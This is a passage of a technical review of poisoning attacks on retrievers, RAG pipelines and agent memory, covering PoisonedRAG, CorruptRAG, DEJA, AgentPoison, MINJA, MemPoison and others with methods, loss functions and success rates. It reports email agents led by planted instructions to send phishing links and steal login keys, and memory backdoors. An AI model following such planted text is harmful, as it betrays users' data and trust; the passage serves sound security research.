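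Dot-product scoring doesn't always make a model easy to attack, though. ANCE and mMPNet both use it, yet they resisted GASLITE better than Arctic and E5 when the attacker inserted one or ten passages targeting a known concept. Ben-Tov and Sharif don't know why the attack can produce very long vectors on Contriever but not on mMPNet. For ANCE, a likely reason is that its last layer normalises the output, which limits how much the vector's length can vary.

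### Crowded directions

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular. The squared components of a length-1 vector sum to 1, so in 768 dimensions each squared component averages 1/768. The typical cosine between two random vectors is therefore about 1/√768, or 0.036.

In many embedding models, the vectors crowd together (anisotropy). Ben-Tov and Sharif found this crowding in E5 but not in MiniLM, and E5 was consistently easier to attack. As a control in their test on known queries, they measured the similarity between 50 random queries and unrelated malicious statements. The table lists those similarities alongside the success of one GASLITE passage on a known concept, for the five models that use cosine similarity.

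| Model | Mean cosine, unrelated statement and query | Appeared@10 |
|---|---|---|
| aMPNet | 0.001 | 5.0% |
| MiniLM | 0.016 | 12.4% |
| Arctic | 0.166 | 51.4% |
| GTR-T5 | 0.397 | 17.0% |
| E5 | 0.685 | 42.6% |

The two models with almost no crowding are the hardest to attack, but among the other three, vulnerability doesn't consistently rise with crowding. Arctic is less crowded than GTR-T5 but three times as vulnerable. Five models is a small sample, and they differ in other ways too. For example, MiniLM has half as many layers and dimensions as E5.

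There is a good geometric reason to expect some effect. If $n$ query vectors of length 1 have an average pairwise cosine of $m$, the length of their centroid $c$ is given by

$$\lVert c \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{n} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{n}\right) m$$

For large $n$, the length is about $\sqrt{m}$, so the highest mean cosine that one passage can reach is also about $\sqrt{m}$. This maximum is about 0.2 when $m = 0.04$ and about 0.8 when $m = 0.64$.

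Crowding raises the scores of benign passages too, but by less than it raises the score of a planted passage. Suppose every benign text and every query combines one shared direction with a part of its own, and the shared direction accounts for a fraction $m$ of the squared length. A benign passage whose own part has cosine $r$ with the query's own part then scores $m + (1 - m)r$. A planted passage that lies exactly on the shared direction scores $\sqrt{m}$ for every query. With $m$ = 0.64, it outscores every benign passage with $r$ below 0.44. With $m$ = 0.04, it outscores only those with $r$ below 0.17. Crowding therefore helps the attacker in this simple model, but a benign passage that closely matches the query still outscores the planted one.

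Crowding is common. *Correcting Mean Bias in Text Embeddings* (2025) reports that the average vector has a length of at least 0.75 in 20 of 38 models, which corresponds to an average cosine of about 0.56 or more. The paper corrects this by removing the shared direction from each vector and rescaling the rest to length 1. On Arctic, this raised the average score on ordinary benchmark tasks by 0.57 percentage points, while removing a random direction did almost nothing. Running GASLITE before and after this correction would be an easy way to test whether crowding causes vulnerability.

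### Hubs

Hubs, vectors that lie near unusually many others, also arise without an attacker. In high-dimensional data, most points are at similar distances from each other, so a point slightly closer to the centre can be the nearest neighbour of many others.

Attackers who target a centroid are deliberately trying to create a hub. Zhang, Suya and colleagues did this with images in *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024). They used ImageBind, which places images and text in the same space, to search 5,000 photos with 25,000 captions. They then altered the pixels of an arbitrary photo to move its embedding towards the centroid of 100 random captions, changing each colour value by at most 16 on a scale of 255.

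That one image ranked first for 21,136 of the 25,000 captions, compared with 102 for the strongest natural hub. Across 100 repetitions with different photos, the planted image ranked first for 85.1% of captions on average, and the share of captions with a correct photo in first place fell from 48.4% to 10.9%. The correct photo was usually still in the top ten.

This worked so well because ImageBind keeps images and texts in somewhat separate regions, so a photo and its own caption have a mean cosine of only 0.311. The planted image reached a mean cosine of 0.392 with all the captions, which made it closer to a typical caption than the correct photo was. The centroid itself would have reached 0.454. Even the most central real caption was a much weaker target than the centroid, and an image aimed at it ranked first for only 11.8% of captions.

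These numbers are a poor guide to attacks on agents that search text with text. When Zhang and colleagues searched images with images, where there is no gap between regions to exploit, the planted image ranked first for only 5.5% of queries on ImageBind. It made the top ten for 87.7%, but from a pool of only about 200 images. In the most resistant case, the planted image ranked first only 1.9 times as often as the strongest natural hub. An attacker can also adjust pixels gradually, which isn't possible with tokens. On most text models, a single GASLITE passage aimed at arbitrary queries reached the top ten for about 0% of them.

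### Broad and narrow targets

In the centroid formula, $m$ is high for a set of questions about mortgages and low for a set of questions on all topics, so a single passage can cover only the narrower set well.

Zhang and colleagues tested images aimed at narrow groups of captions. When they divided the captions into 1,000 clusters of similar meaning, an image aimed at one cluster ranked first for 100% of its captions. The figure was only 28.6% when they grouped captions by a shared word, presumably because such captions can describe very different scenes. Both tests used the same captions the attacker had targeted, which makes the attack look stronger. But images aimed at clusters of captions from a separate video dataset still ranked first for 91.1% of the matching photo captions.

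A standard correction for natural hubs lowers the scores of items that rank highly for many typical queries. It reduced the share of captions for which the universal image ranked first from 85.1% to 0%. For images aimed at one cluster, the share fell only from 100% to 95.3%. Hubness in the whole collection therefore matters for attacks on all queries at once, but an attacker targeting one narrow topic hardly needs it.

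Ben-Tov and Sharif saw a similar pattern when they reused passages optimised for general web queries on other datasets. The passages worked particularly well on specialised datasets, such as scientific claims and finance questions. The researchers suggest that narrow topics are easier to cover. Collection size may matter just as much, since the scientific dataset has about 5,000 passages and the original has 8.8 million.

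### Retrievers built on large language models

Most of the models discussed so far have about 110 million parameters, but many newer retrievers start from a large language model with several billion. In *On the Robustness of LLM-Based Dense Retrievers*, Li, Eustratiadis and colleagues (2026) attacked six of these newer models and two older designs. They had reproduced HotFlip the year before, and they used their faster version of it again. With full access to each model's weights, they planted 10 or 50 passages of 50 tokens each in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million, and tested on new queries. The table gives appeared@20 in per cent, averaged over five runs, with the models in order of release.

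| Retriever | Released | Natural Questions, 10 / 50 passages | MS MARCO, 10 / 50 | HotpotQA, 10 / 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contriever-MS | January 2022 | 78.8 / 94.8 | 49.0 / 89.3 | 94.4 / 99.5 |
| BGE-M3 | January 2024 | 6.3 / 21.2 | 0.6 / 6.1 | 22.7 / 55.0 |
| Linq | May 2024 | 4.5 / 14.8 | 0.0 / 0.7 | 15.6 / 43.8 |
| GTE | June 2024 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| ReasonIR | April 2025 | 0.8 / 3.8 | 0.0 / 0.1 | 0.1 / 0.7 |
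| Qwen3 | July 2025 | 1.3 / 5.2 | 0.0 / 0.3 | 0.8 / 11.0 |
| DIVER | August 2025 | 10.6 / 20.7 | 5.6 / 8.4 | 3.7 / 13.5 |
| ReasonEmbed | October 2025 | 5.4 / 11.9 | 5.4 / 10.1 | 8.7 / 24.1 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the strongest retrievers based on language models resist poisoning better than older designs. GTE, ReasonIR and Qwen3 did, but the comparison includes only two older models. One of them, Contriever-MS, is the only model in the comparison that uses the dot product. The other, BGE-M3, resisted poisoning better than DIVER and ReasonEmbed on MS MARCO. Among the six newer models, later releases weren't necessarily more resistant. GTE, the most resistant, came out in June 2024, and ReasonEmbed, the latest, was among the weaker ones.

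Larger models may be harder to attack. Within the Qwen3 family, appeared@20 on HotpotQA with 50 passages fell from 25.1% for the 0.6-billion-parameter version to 11.0% for the 8-billion-parameter version. But on Natural Questions, the middle-sized version resisted the attack slightly better than the largest.

Li and colleagues also tested the effect of crowding, leaving out Contriever-MS because vector length would distort the comparison. On MS MARCO, models with a higher average cosine between documents were much easier to poison (a correlation of 0.91). They report no significant link on the other two datasets. The MS MARCO result is weak evidence because it rests on seven models, four of which had success rates below 1%.

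They then tried to change the geometry directly with extra training, which cut the smallest Qwen3 model's average cosine from 0.80 to 0.14 on a finance dataset without hurting its search results. The model didn't consistently handle typos, synonyms and other changes to the query any better. They didn't repeat the poisoning attack on this model, so it is still unknown whether reducing crowding protects against planted text. They also couldn't explain GTE's perfect score. GTE lets each token draw on the words after it as well as those before, but retraining the small Qwen3 model to do the same brought no consistent gain, and GTE's training details are not public.

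GTE's zeros may be partly due to a weak attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif ran GASLITE on three newer models: the smallest Qwen3, the 1.5-billion-parameter Stella, and GTE-ModernBERT (not the GTE in the table). When the attacker knew the exact query, the planted passage reached the top ten every time on all three. When the attacker knew only the concept, Qwen3 and GTE-ModernBERT were about as vulnerable as the average older model, and Stella was slightly more resistant. Running a strong attack on a retriever is a better way to judge its robustness than looking at its age, size or average cosine.

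## Planted documents in retrieval-augmented generation

A planted document must do two things to change a RAG system's answer. The retriever has to return it for the target question, and the language model has to change its answer after reading it. If the document has no effect unless the retriever returns it, then

$$\text{ASR} = P(\text{retrieved}) \times P(\text{answer changes} \mid \text{retrieved})$$

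Ben-Tov and Sharif measured both steps on OpenWebUI, a chat application that answers questions about uploaded files. They uploaded the seven Harry Potter books and hid ten passages at random places in the first. Each passage combined an unflattering portrayal of Harry with a GASLITE trigger. Ben-Tov and Sharif had optimised the passages for web searches about Harry Potter and didn't adapt them to the books. The application then cut the books into chunks, which often mixed planted and genuine text.

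The experiment used 20 questions about how the books portray Harry. The default embedding model, MiniLM, ranked planted text in the top three results for 65% of the questions. GPT-4o-mini's answer turned negative for 35% of the questions, or about 54% of those for which it received planted text. Without the triggers, the retriever returned the same text for 5% of the questions, and no answers turned negative.

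With only twenty questions, the 95% confidence interval for the 35% runs from about 15% to 59%. The 65% is high for MiniLM, which resisted GASLITE better than most models in the tests on 8.8 million web passages. A planted passage probably has much less competition in a collection of seven books.

### One part for each condition

Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *PoisonedRAG*, built each planted text from two parts, one for each condition. Their attacker knows the exact question but can neither inspect nor query the retriever or the language model. They call this black-box, but it is no-box in the terms used here. The attacker chooses a false answer and then

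1. asks a language model to write about 30 words that support it,
2. gives a model only this passage and the question, and checks that it produces the false answer,
3. rewrites the passage if it doesn't, for up to 50 attempts, and
4. puts a copy of the question in front.

In one example, the question is who runs OpenAI, and the planted passage contains the false claim that Tim Cook left Apple to run it. Including a copy of the question in the planted text helps with retrieval because nothing is more similar to a question than the question itself. The method takes little effort, since GPT-4 needed fewer than three attempts per passage on average.

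The main test used 100 factual questions from Natural Questions. Zou and colleagues planted five texts per question among 2,681,468 genuine ones, and the retriever, Contriever, returned the top five texts for each question. PaLM 2, a Google model from 2023, gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions. Before the attack, it had answered 70% correctly. The attack success rate was 99% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and 91% on MS MARCO. On Natural Questions, the rate was no higher when the first part of each planted text was optimised with HotFlip instead of copied from the question.

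They counted an attack as successful whenever the false answer appeared anywhere in the output, even if the model mentioned it only to reject it. When they checked the answers by hand, the attack success rate (ASR) was 98% for PaLM 2 but fell from 97% to 92% for GPT-4.

They also planted each part separately. Because they planted five texts and the system retrieved five, their retrieval score equals the average fraction of retrieved texts that were planted.

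| Planted text, Natural Questions | Average share of the top five | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 100% | 3% |
| False passage only | 48% | 69% |
| Question and false passage | 96% | 97% |
| Instruction containing the question and the false answer | 73% | 62% |

Planted documents that contain only the question fill the top five search results but give the model nothing false to repeat. The false passage often works without the question, because a passage that answers a question also resembles it. On HotpotQA, the false passage alone had an attack success rate (ASR) of 100%, so copying the question was unnecessary.

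The 97% comes from a test that strongly favours the attacker. Nearly all of the five retrieved texts were planted, so the model rarely received any evidence for the correct answer. When Zou and colleagues retrieved more than five texts, the extra ones were genuine and the ASR fell. The ASR was also lower for an agent that could search repeatedly before answering, at 72% on Natural Questions, 58% on HotpotQA and 52% on MS MARCO. One likely reason is that the agent writes its own search queries, which may differ from the question the attacker copied.

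### One document instead of five

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that planting five texts per question takes a lot of effort and is easy to notice. They checked 50 Natural Questions queries with no attack under way and found that most had fewer than three relevant passages in the top five results. Five planted texts would therefore outnumber the genuine evidence, while a single planted text would often appear alongside one or two passages that support the correct answer.

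In one experiment, PoisonedRAG was limited to one planted text per question and tested with four OpenAI models. The retriever still returned that text for 99% of the questions, but the attack success rate on Natural Questions fell to between 52% and 69%. Nearly all the failures therefore happened after retrieval.

Their own attack, CorruptRAG, keeps the copied question but changes the rest. The planted text describes the correct answer as a mistake from outdated sources and the false one as confirmed by the latest data. The attacker has to know the correct answer, which is usually easy to look up. The table shows how one planted text performed with GPT-4o-mini. The last column is the ASR divided by the retrieval rate.

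| One planted text, Natural Questions | Retrieved | ASR | ASR when retrieved |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG | 99% | 69% | 70% |
| Instruction to give the false answer | 90% | 85% | 94% |
| CorruptRAG | 98% | 97% | 99% |

The attack success rate (ASR) was lower for all three with GPT-4o, at 52%, 67% and 89%. Retrieving up to 30 passages instead of five hardly weakened CorruptRAG. A defence that supplies extra correct information cut the ASR of PoisonedRAG's single text from 69% to 14%, but CorruptRAG's only from 97% to 80%. Adding correct information is much less effective against a planted text that explains away the opposing evidence than against one that simply contradicts it.

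This version of CorruptRAG targets one question and may not work on related ones. If the planted text states that we live in the 19th century, the system may repeat this when asked which century it is, but still answer "no" when asked whether it is the 19th. In a second version, a language model rewrites the text as a more natural statement of the false fact, so that it can also affect answers to related questions. Its ASR on the original questions was about the same as the first version's.

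### Text that reads normally

A passage that starts with a copy of the question looks odd to a human reader, and one with an optimised trigger looks odder. A program can detect some of these passages by their perplexity, which measures how poorly a language model predicts the text.

*SilentRetrieval* keeps perplexity low by starting from a genuine passage. The attacker takes the passage that ranks first for the question and swaps up to three tokens at a time to keep it similar to the question, rejecting any version with a perplexity above 50. A language model then adds a sentence that states the false claim in the passage's style. The attack takes about 15 minutes per document and requires the retriever's weights and a copy of the top-ranked passage.

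The token swaps make the passage more likely to rank in the top ten after the attacker adds the false claim. The passage reached the top ten for 84.6% of the questions with the swaps, compared with 38.2% when the attacker added the claim to the original passage.

The main test planted one document per question among 361,000 passages and used Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023. The planted document reached the top five results for 76.8% of the questions, and a judge model classified the answer as endorsing the false claim for 57.5%. The planted documents had an average perplexity of 32.4, close to the 28.4 of genuine passages. Human annotators flagged 14.7% of them as suspicious, compared with 56.7% of PoisonedRAG's documents and 7.3% of genuine ones. With 150 documents of each type, the gap between 14.7% and 7.3% could be due to chance.

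The 57.5% figure probably overstates how well the attack works. The optimised passages had an ASR of 21.3% even before the attacker added the false claim, a result the paper calls incidental. It also reports an ASR of 38.4% for Zhong and colleagues' method, which is designed only to get passages retrieved and had an ASR of 1% in Zou and colleagues' tests. A text that doesn't contain the false answer should almost never produce it, so some of these successes may come from the way answers were scored.

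The paper also re-ran PoisonedRAG under the same conditions and measured an attack success rate of 48.2%, about half the original 97%. It attributes the difference to using one document instead of five, different target answers, a judge model instead of text matching, and a different collection. The answering model also differed.

About 18% of *SilentRetrieval*'s failures involved well-established facts, such as the speed of light, for which the model relied on what it had learned in training rather than on the planted document.

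### Useless answers instead of false ones

An attacker can also make a RAG system useless without making it state a falsehood. Earlier attacks did this by provoking refusals, which users quickly notice. In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) instead aim for soft failures, which are fluent, relevant answers that never settle the question.

In the DEJA attack, each planted document starts with the question. A passage full of related words follows, which helps with retrieval and hints at some complication. The last part gives the model a reason to hedge, for example by claiming that the sources conflict.

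An evolutionary algorithm improves this last part. It keeps five candidates, gives each to the target language model, and has GPT-4.1 mini rate the usefulness of the answer from 1 to 5. It then rewrites the best candidates for up to ten rounds, aiming for a score of 3. Scores from 2 to 3.5 count as soft failures, and lower scores count as hard failures, such as refusals.

In one test, the system was asked where the film *The Great Outdoors* takes place. Before the attack, it answered Bass Lake, California, and scored 5.0. Afterwards, it listed Bass Lake alongside two other lakes, mentioned conflicting records and recommended consulting several sources, and its score fell to 2.8. A user would probably blame the uncertain answer on poor documentation.

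The researchers tested DEJA only on questions that the system had answered well before the attack. With Llama-2-7B, DEJA caused soft failures on 92% of these questions in Natural Questions and 80% in HotpotQA. The researchers retrieved one extra passage during the attack to keep the planted document from displacing a genuine one, so the failures came from the planted text itself. In a system that retrieves a fixed number of passages, $k$, the document could also displace useful evidence.

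GPT-4.1 mini both guided the attack and graded the results, so DEJA might be overfitted to this judge. That doesn't seem to explain much of its success. In a separate comparison on Natural Questions, the soft-failure rate was 91% with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge and between 81% and 89% with three other judges.

DEJA also worked on newer models, though less consistently. Documents optimised for each model produced soft failure rates of 94% on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 76% on GPT-4.1 mini and 58% on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Documents optimised for Llama-2-7B still produced rates of 71%, 67% and 47% on these models, so an attacker doesn't need access to the target. In another test on Natural Questions, the rate was 84% for Llama-3-8B but only 53% for the newer Qwen3-4B.

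### Instructions in retrieved text

A planted document can also contain instructions for an agent. In January 2026, Chang and colleagues used their trigger search, which needs only embeddings from the target model, to get such instructions retrieved, planting one item per question.

By default, the program tests 5,000 ten-token triggers in each of 30 rounds, or 150,000 embeddings per question. For public embedding models, this took two to eight minutes on one graphics card. A trigger optimised for one instruction also made other malicious texts more similar to the question, so the attacker can reuse it.

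Each of the 11 collections was tested with 100 questions. On seven of them, a trigger of five to ten tokens put the planted document in the top five results for nearly every question. MS MARCO and ArguAna, a collection of debate arguments, were harder and needed about 15 tokens to reach rates that were typically above 80%. On ArguAna, copying the question in front of the instruction achieved a rate of only about 20%.

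The attack was more likely to succeed when the genuine passages matched the question less closely, but the size of the collection didn't predict success. On the medical collection NFCorpus, the fifth-ranked genuine passage had an average cosine similarity of about 0.64 with the question, and the attack always succeeded. On MS MARCO, this similarity averaged 0.75 when the attack succeeded and was as high as 0.82 when it failed.

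The attacker also has to guess the embedding model. Triggers optimised on the smallest Qwen3 embedding model worked on OpenAI's model only about 10% of the time. Triggers optimised on OpenAI's model transferred much better, working an average of 74% of the time across the models tested.

In a plain RAG system, one planted document with the instruction to answer "Yes" to every question made most of the 11 language models comply nearly every time. Models trained to follow instructions were generally more vulnerable, and larger models were no safer.

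The tests on agents used one employee's mailbox from the Enron archive, a public collection of real company emails. Claude Sonnet 4 wrote ten questions that this employee might ask, and the attacker planted one email for each question. The first system tested was a single agent that could search the mailbox, look up contacts, send emails and run Python code. A second system divided similar work among several agents.

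The table compares emails that began with a copy of the question with emails that began with a trigger and the question. Each figure is the average attack success rate (ASR) over five runs.

| Attacker's goal | GPT-4o, question only | GPT-4o, trigger and question | GPT-4o-mini, question only | GPT-4o-mini, trigger and question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give a chosen answer | 14% | 16% | 0% | 4% |
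| Send an email with a phishing link | 38% | 84% | 51% | 74% |
| Copy the instruction into outgoing email | 8% | 18% | 46% | 64% |
| Email all contacts | 99% | 98% | 64% | 84% |
| Steal login keys, one agent | 2% | 2% | 18% | 22% |
| Steal login keys, several agents | 56% | 80% | 56% | 36% |

The 80% figure that the paper highlights applies only to GPT-4o in the multi-agent system. With a single agent, the same model almost never ran the malicious code, but it nearly always emailed all the contacts. An agent's refusal to run suspicious code is therefore weak evidence that it won't misuse its ordinary tools.

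Chang and colleagues suggest that dividing the work among several agents made GPT-4o less careful. The agent that runs the code receives it from another agent it trusts and never sees the planted email. Their explanation is plausible, but they also rewrote the malicious instruction for the multi-agent system, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dividing the work.

The trigger mattered less in the mailbox than in the large collections. Copying the question put the email in the top five every time for all goals except the self-copying phishing email, which reached the top five 56% of the time with GPT-4o and 63% with GPT-4o-mini. The agents often rewrote the question before searching, which makes a copied question less reliable, but a single mailbox may have few competing emails.

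Some differences in the table must therefore come from what happened after retrieval. When Chang and colleagues placed the malicious instruction directly in the context without a trigger, the multi-agent system stole the keys in 58% of runs with GPT-4o and 54% with GPT-4o-mini. Adding the trigger and the question raised the rate to 80% with GPT-4o but lowered it to 36% with GPT-4o-mini. The researchers suggest that an email that closely matches the question is more likely to influence the agent, but this can't explain the drop for GPT-4o-mini. The test used ten questions and five runs, so some of these differences may be noise.

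All of these tests used embedding search alone. Chang and colleagues didn't test systems that also match words or rerank the results.

### Comparing the assumptions

The headline rates come from very different attackers and goals. The first four rows are results on Natural Questions.

| Study | What the attacker knows | Planted texts | Answering model | Goal | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zou and colleagues | Question | 5 per question | PaLM 2 (2023) | False answer | 97% |
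| Zhang, Chen and colleagues | Question, correct answer | 1 per question | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | False answer | 97% |
| *SilentRetrieval* | Question, retriever's weights, top-ranked passage | 1 per question | Llama-2-7B (2023) | False answer | 57.5% |
| Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues | Question, target model's answers | 1 per question | Llama-2-7B (2023) | Soft failure | 92% |
| Chang and colleagues | Question, embedding interface | 1 per question | GPT-4o (2024), several agents | Stolen login keys | 80% |
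| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Topic, retriever's weights | 10 in total | GPT-4o-mini (2024) | Negative portrayal | 35% |

Five of the six attackers know the question in advance, but they don't need its exact wording. When GPT-4 paraphrased the questions, PoisonedRAG's ASR with five texts fell only from 97% to 87%, and CorruptRAG's with one text fell from 97% to 91%. An attacker can often guess what people will ask about a well-known product or a company's travel policy. Preparing a false answer for every question on a topic is much harder, so an attacker who knows only the topic is better off planting text that works for many questions, such as a general opinion or an instruction.

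The effect of collection size depends on the attack. PoisonedRAG's ASR on questions from Natural Questions was 97% with 2.7 million texts and 95% with 21 million. *SilentRetrieval* became weaker as its collection grew from 100,000 to 21 million passages. The share of questions for which its documents reached the top ten fell from 86.4% to 74.2%, and the ASR fell from 59.8% to 41.5%. The attacks probably differ because few genuine passages resemble a question as closely as a copy of it does, while a document that reads like a normal passage competes with more of them. The larger drop in ASR suggests that the retrieved passages also contained more genuine evidence against the planted claim.

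The newest answering models tested in the six studies, including GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, are from 2025, and most of the highest rates come from older models. The retrieval results are probably a better guide to current systems, because Chang and colleagues' triggers also worked on embedding models from 2025.

Newer answering models may be better at detecting suspicious instructions or rejecting false claims about well-known facts. But developers use RAG largely to supply information the model didn't learn in training. If someone plants a false version of a company's travel policy, even a capable model can check it only against the other retrieved passages.

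## Planted records in agent memory

Many agents keep a long-term memory so they can reuse earlier work and remember what users have told them. Unlike a document collection, this memory grows as the agent adds records after each task. These records often include material from web pages, emails or other users, so an attacker may be able to plant one without access to the database.

### How one record affects many sessions

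Some memories store past tasks with the steps that solved them. *AgentPoison* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) describes such a memory as a set of pairs, each containing an earlier query and its solution. The agent embeds the new query, finds the stored queries with the highest cosine similarity, and puts them and their solutions in its prompt as worked examples. Other memories store facts or notes that a language model has extracted from conversations.

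Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write the cycle as a read before each session and a write after it:

$$c_t = \rho(M_{t-1}, x_t), \qquad M_t = U(M_{t-1}, s_t)$$

Here $x_t$ is the user's request in session $t$, and $c_t$ is the text that the retrieval method $\rho$ returns from the memory $M_{t-1}$. The write operation $U$ then updates the memory with $s_t$, the record of what happened.

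In one example, an email falsely claims that the user wants outgoing invoices forwarded to another address. If an agent without memory acts on this claim, it leaks one invoice, but an agent with memory may store the claim as a preference and apply it to every later invoice, long after the email has left its context. It may also store a record each time it forwards an invoice, and these records make the false preference look like established practice.

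### AgentPoison

Chen and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of access, who can add records to the memory, has the weights of the embedding model, and can get a trigger into the user's query. The attacker wants to create a backdoor, so that queries with the trigger lead to a harmful action and all other queries work as usual.

A planted document normally has to lie close to queries that users already write, where it competes with genuine documents. AgentPoison instead moves the query, by putting the same trigger in the user's query and in the planted records. The attacker chooses a trigger that moves any text containing it into a small, otherwise empty region of the embedding space.

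Suppose the memory holds two genuine records, A = (1, 0) and B = (0.8, 0.6), and a planted record P = (−0.6, 0.8). An ordinary query at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.96 with A, 0.94 with B and −0.35 with P. Adding the trigger moves the query to (−0.8, 0.6), where it scores 0.96 with P and below zero with both genuine records. Real embeddings rarely point in such different directions, but the ranking changes in the same way.

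To find the trigger $\tau$, the attacker takes sample queries $q_1, \dots, q_m$ and groups the genuine records into clusters with centres $c_1, \dots, c_N$. Writing $q_j \oplus \tau$ for a query with the trigger inserted, the attacker solves

$$\min_\tau \; L_{\text{uni}} + \lambda L_{\text{cpt}} \quad \text{subject to} \quad L_{\text{tar}} \le \eta_{\text{tar}}, \; L_{\text{coh}} \le \eta_{\text{coh}}$$

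The uniqueness loss rewards distance from the genuine records:

$$L_{\text{uni}} = -\frac{1}{Nm} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert E(q_j \oplus \tau) - c_n \rVert$$

The compactness loss pulls the triggered queries towards their own average, $\bar{E}$:

$$L_{\text{cpt}} = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \lVert E(q_j \oplus \tau) - \bar{E} \rVert$$

The weight $\lambda$ balances the two. The target loss $L_{\text{tar}}$ is the negative of the average probability that the language model produces the harmful action after reading the retrieved records. The coherence loss $L_{\text{coh}}$ is the logarithm of the triggered query's perplexity under a small language model, so limiting it keeps the text readable. The search builds on HotFlip.

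Chen and colleagues tested three agents, each with two language models and two retrievers. They measured retrieval success by the top-k domination rate, which is how often every retrieved record was planted. The table gives the range over the four combinations of model and retriever.

| Agent | Planted records | Retrieval | Harmful action after successful retrieval | Final effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
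| Driving | 20 among 23,000 | 78–84% | 65–95% | 55–60% |
| Question answering | 4 among 10,000 | 58–67% | 22–74% | 59–73% |
| Health records | 2 among 700 | 97–100% | 8–98% | 54–69% |

The paper's headline success rate of over 80% matches the average for retrieval, 81.2%. The final effect, such as a dangerous change in the car's path, occurred in 62.6% of cases on average. Even that figure probably overstates the attack's effect, because in question answering the final effect is a wrong or unhelpful answer, and the same agents got 33–53% of questions wrong without an attack.

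Performance on normal tasks hardly changed. Chen and colleagues report an average drop of 0.74%, and the largest drop in any combination was four percentage points.

### Planting records through ordinary queries

In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) removed the need for write access with MINJA, an attack on agents whose users share one memory. The attacker is an ordinary user who can't add anything to other people's queries.

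The attacker wants the agent to confuse two things, such as two patients, whenever someone asks about the first. To plant the false link, the attacker

1. asks a normal question about the first patient and appends a claim that this patient's data now sits under the second patient's number,
2. lets the agent answer, which usually makes it repeat the claim as its first reasoning step and store the exchange,
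3. asks again with part of the claim removed, so that the agent fills the gap by copying its earlier reasoning, and
4. continues until the question contains no claim at all.

The last records pair a normal question with false reasoning that the agent wrote itself. Because the questions resemble those a real user would ask, the retriever is likely to return these records. In these tests, the agents retrieved the three to five records with the highest cosine similarity to the query, using MiniLM or an OpenAI embedding model.

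Dong and colleagues tested a shopping agent, a health-records agent and a question-answering agent. They used nine pairs of terms for each combination of agent, dataset and language model. The attacker sent 10 or 15 queries per pair, mixed with 30 or 50 from other users. On average, 98.2% of the attack queries produced the false reasoning, and the agent then repeated it for 76.8% of new queries about the victim. The repetition rate ranged from 57% on MIMIC-III, a hospital database, to 99% for shopping with GPT-4o.

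More genuine records weakened the attack on one of the three datasets tested, MIMIC-III, where success fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary queries rose from 25 to 100. Success on the other two stayed above 80%. Dong and colleagues suggest that questions in MIMIC-III are short and alike, so records about other patients compete with the planted ones.

None of those ordinary queries mentioned the victim, though, which helped the attacker. Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, started with six genuine records in memory, two of them about the victim. The attack's success rate fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to 0% with Llama-3.1-8B. They tested only one pair of patients, sent two attack queries instead of 15, and ranked records by edit distance (the number of single-character changes between two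 texts) instead of embeddings. The drop may differ in size on other systems, but a patient who already has records in memory is probably much harder to target than one who doesn't.

### False records of success

In *MemoryGraft*, Srivastava and He (2025) targeted a data-analysis agent in MetaGPT, an open-source agent framework. The agent treats stored experiences as examples of good practice. The attacker supplies a file that looks like ordinary project documentation but contains code. When the agent runs the code, it builds a memory store that includes false records of successful work. These records recommend shortcuts such as skipping validation, and the agent can retrieve them without a trigger.

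The agent searches by both word matching and embeddings, and uses the top three results from each. This helps the attacker, because a planted record has to rank in the top three of only one search. A system that adds the two scores together would be harder to fool with a record that scores well in only one search.

The store held 100 genuine records and 10 planted ones. Across 12 test queries, the agent retrieved 48 records, of which 23 (47.9%) were planted. The test queries and the planted records both covered topics such as anonymisation and data formats, so the planted share would probably be lower for a broader range of work. Srivastava and He write that the agent adopted the unsafe shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval.

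The attack also assumes that the agent runs code from a file it has just read. An attacker who can count on that has more direct ways to cause harm.

### Memory that chooses what to keep

AgentPoison and MINJA assume that the memory stores text unchanged. Many current systems instead have a language model extract what seems important and rewrite it. *MemPoison* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found that this step breaks the earlier attacks, because the model may drop a meaningless trigger as noise, store it separately from the harmful content, or reword it so that it no longer matches the query.

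Their own attack has a remedy for each problem. GPT-4 first writes a sentence that ties the trigger to the harmful content, so that the two make sense only together. The optimiser then favours triggers that look like the name of a person, place or organisation, because language models tend to copy names exactly. Finally, two losses shape the embeddings much as in AgentPoison. One pulls triggered texts together. The other pushes them away from genuine records, but stops once they are a set distance $\delta$ apart:

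$$L_{\text{iso}} = \frac{1}{Nm} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \max\left(0, \; \delta - \lVert E(T(\tau, s_j)) - c_n \rVert\right)$$

Here $T(\tau, s_j)$ is the sentence that joins the trigger to a sample text $s_j$. The attacker optimises the trigger on a surrogate embedding model and plants the sentence through a shared chat, or a web page or email that the victim's agent reads. For the attack to work, a later query must contain the trigger, which the attacker can hide in material the user asks the agent to summarise.

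Wang, Yang and colleagues built a personal, a medical and a financial assistant, each with 2,000 genuine records and one planted record. All the memory systems retrieve by embedding similarity. The table shows how often the agent's answer followed the planted content when the query contained the trigger. MINJA has no trigger, so its figures are for the targeted queries. The ranges cover the three assistants.

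| Memory | AgentPoison | MINJA | MemPoison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text stored unchanged | 43–72% | 6–45% | 92–99% |
| A-Mem (linked notes) | 6–31% | 11–26% | 89–90% |
| LangMem (structured records) | 0–2% | 1–3% | 77–83% |
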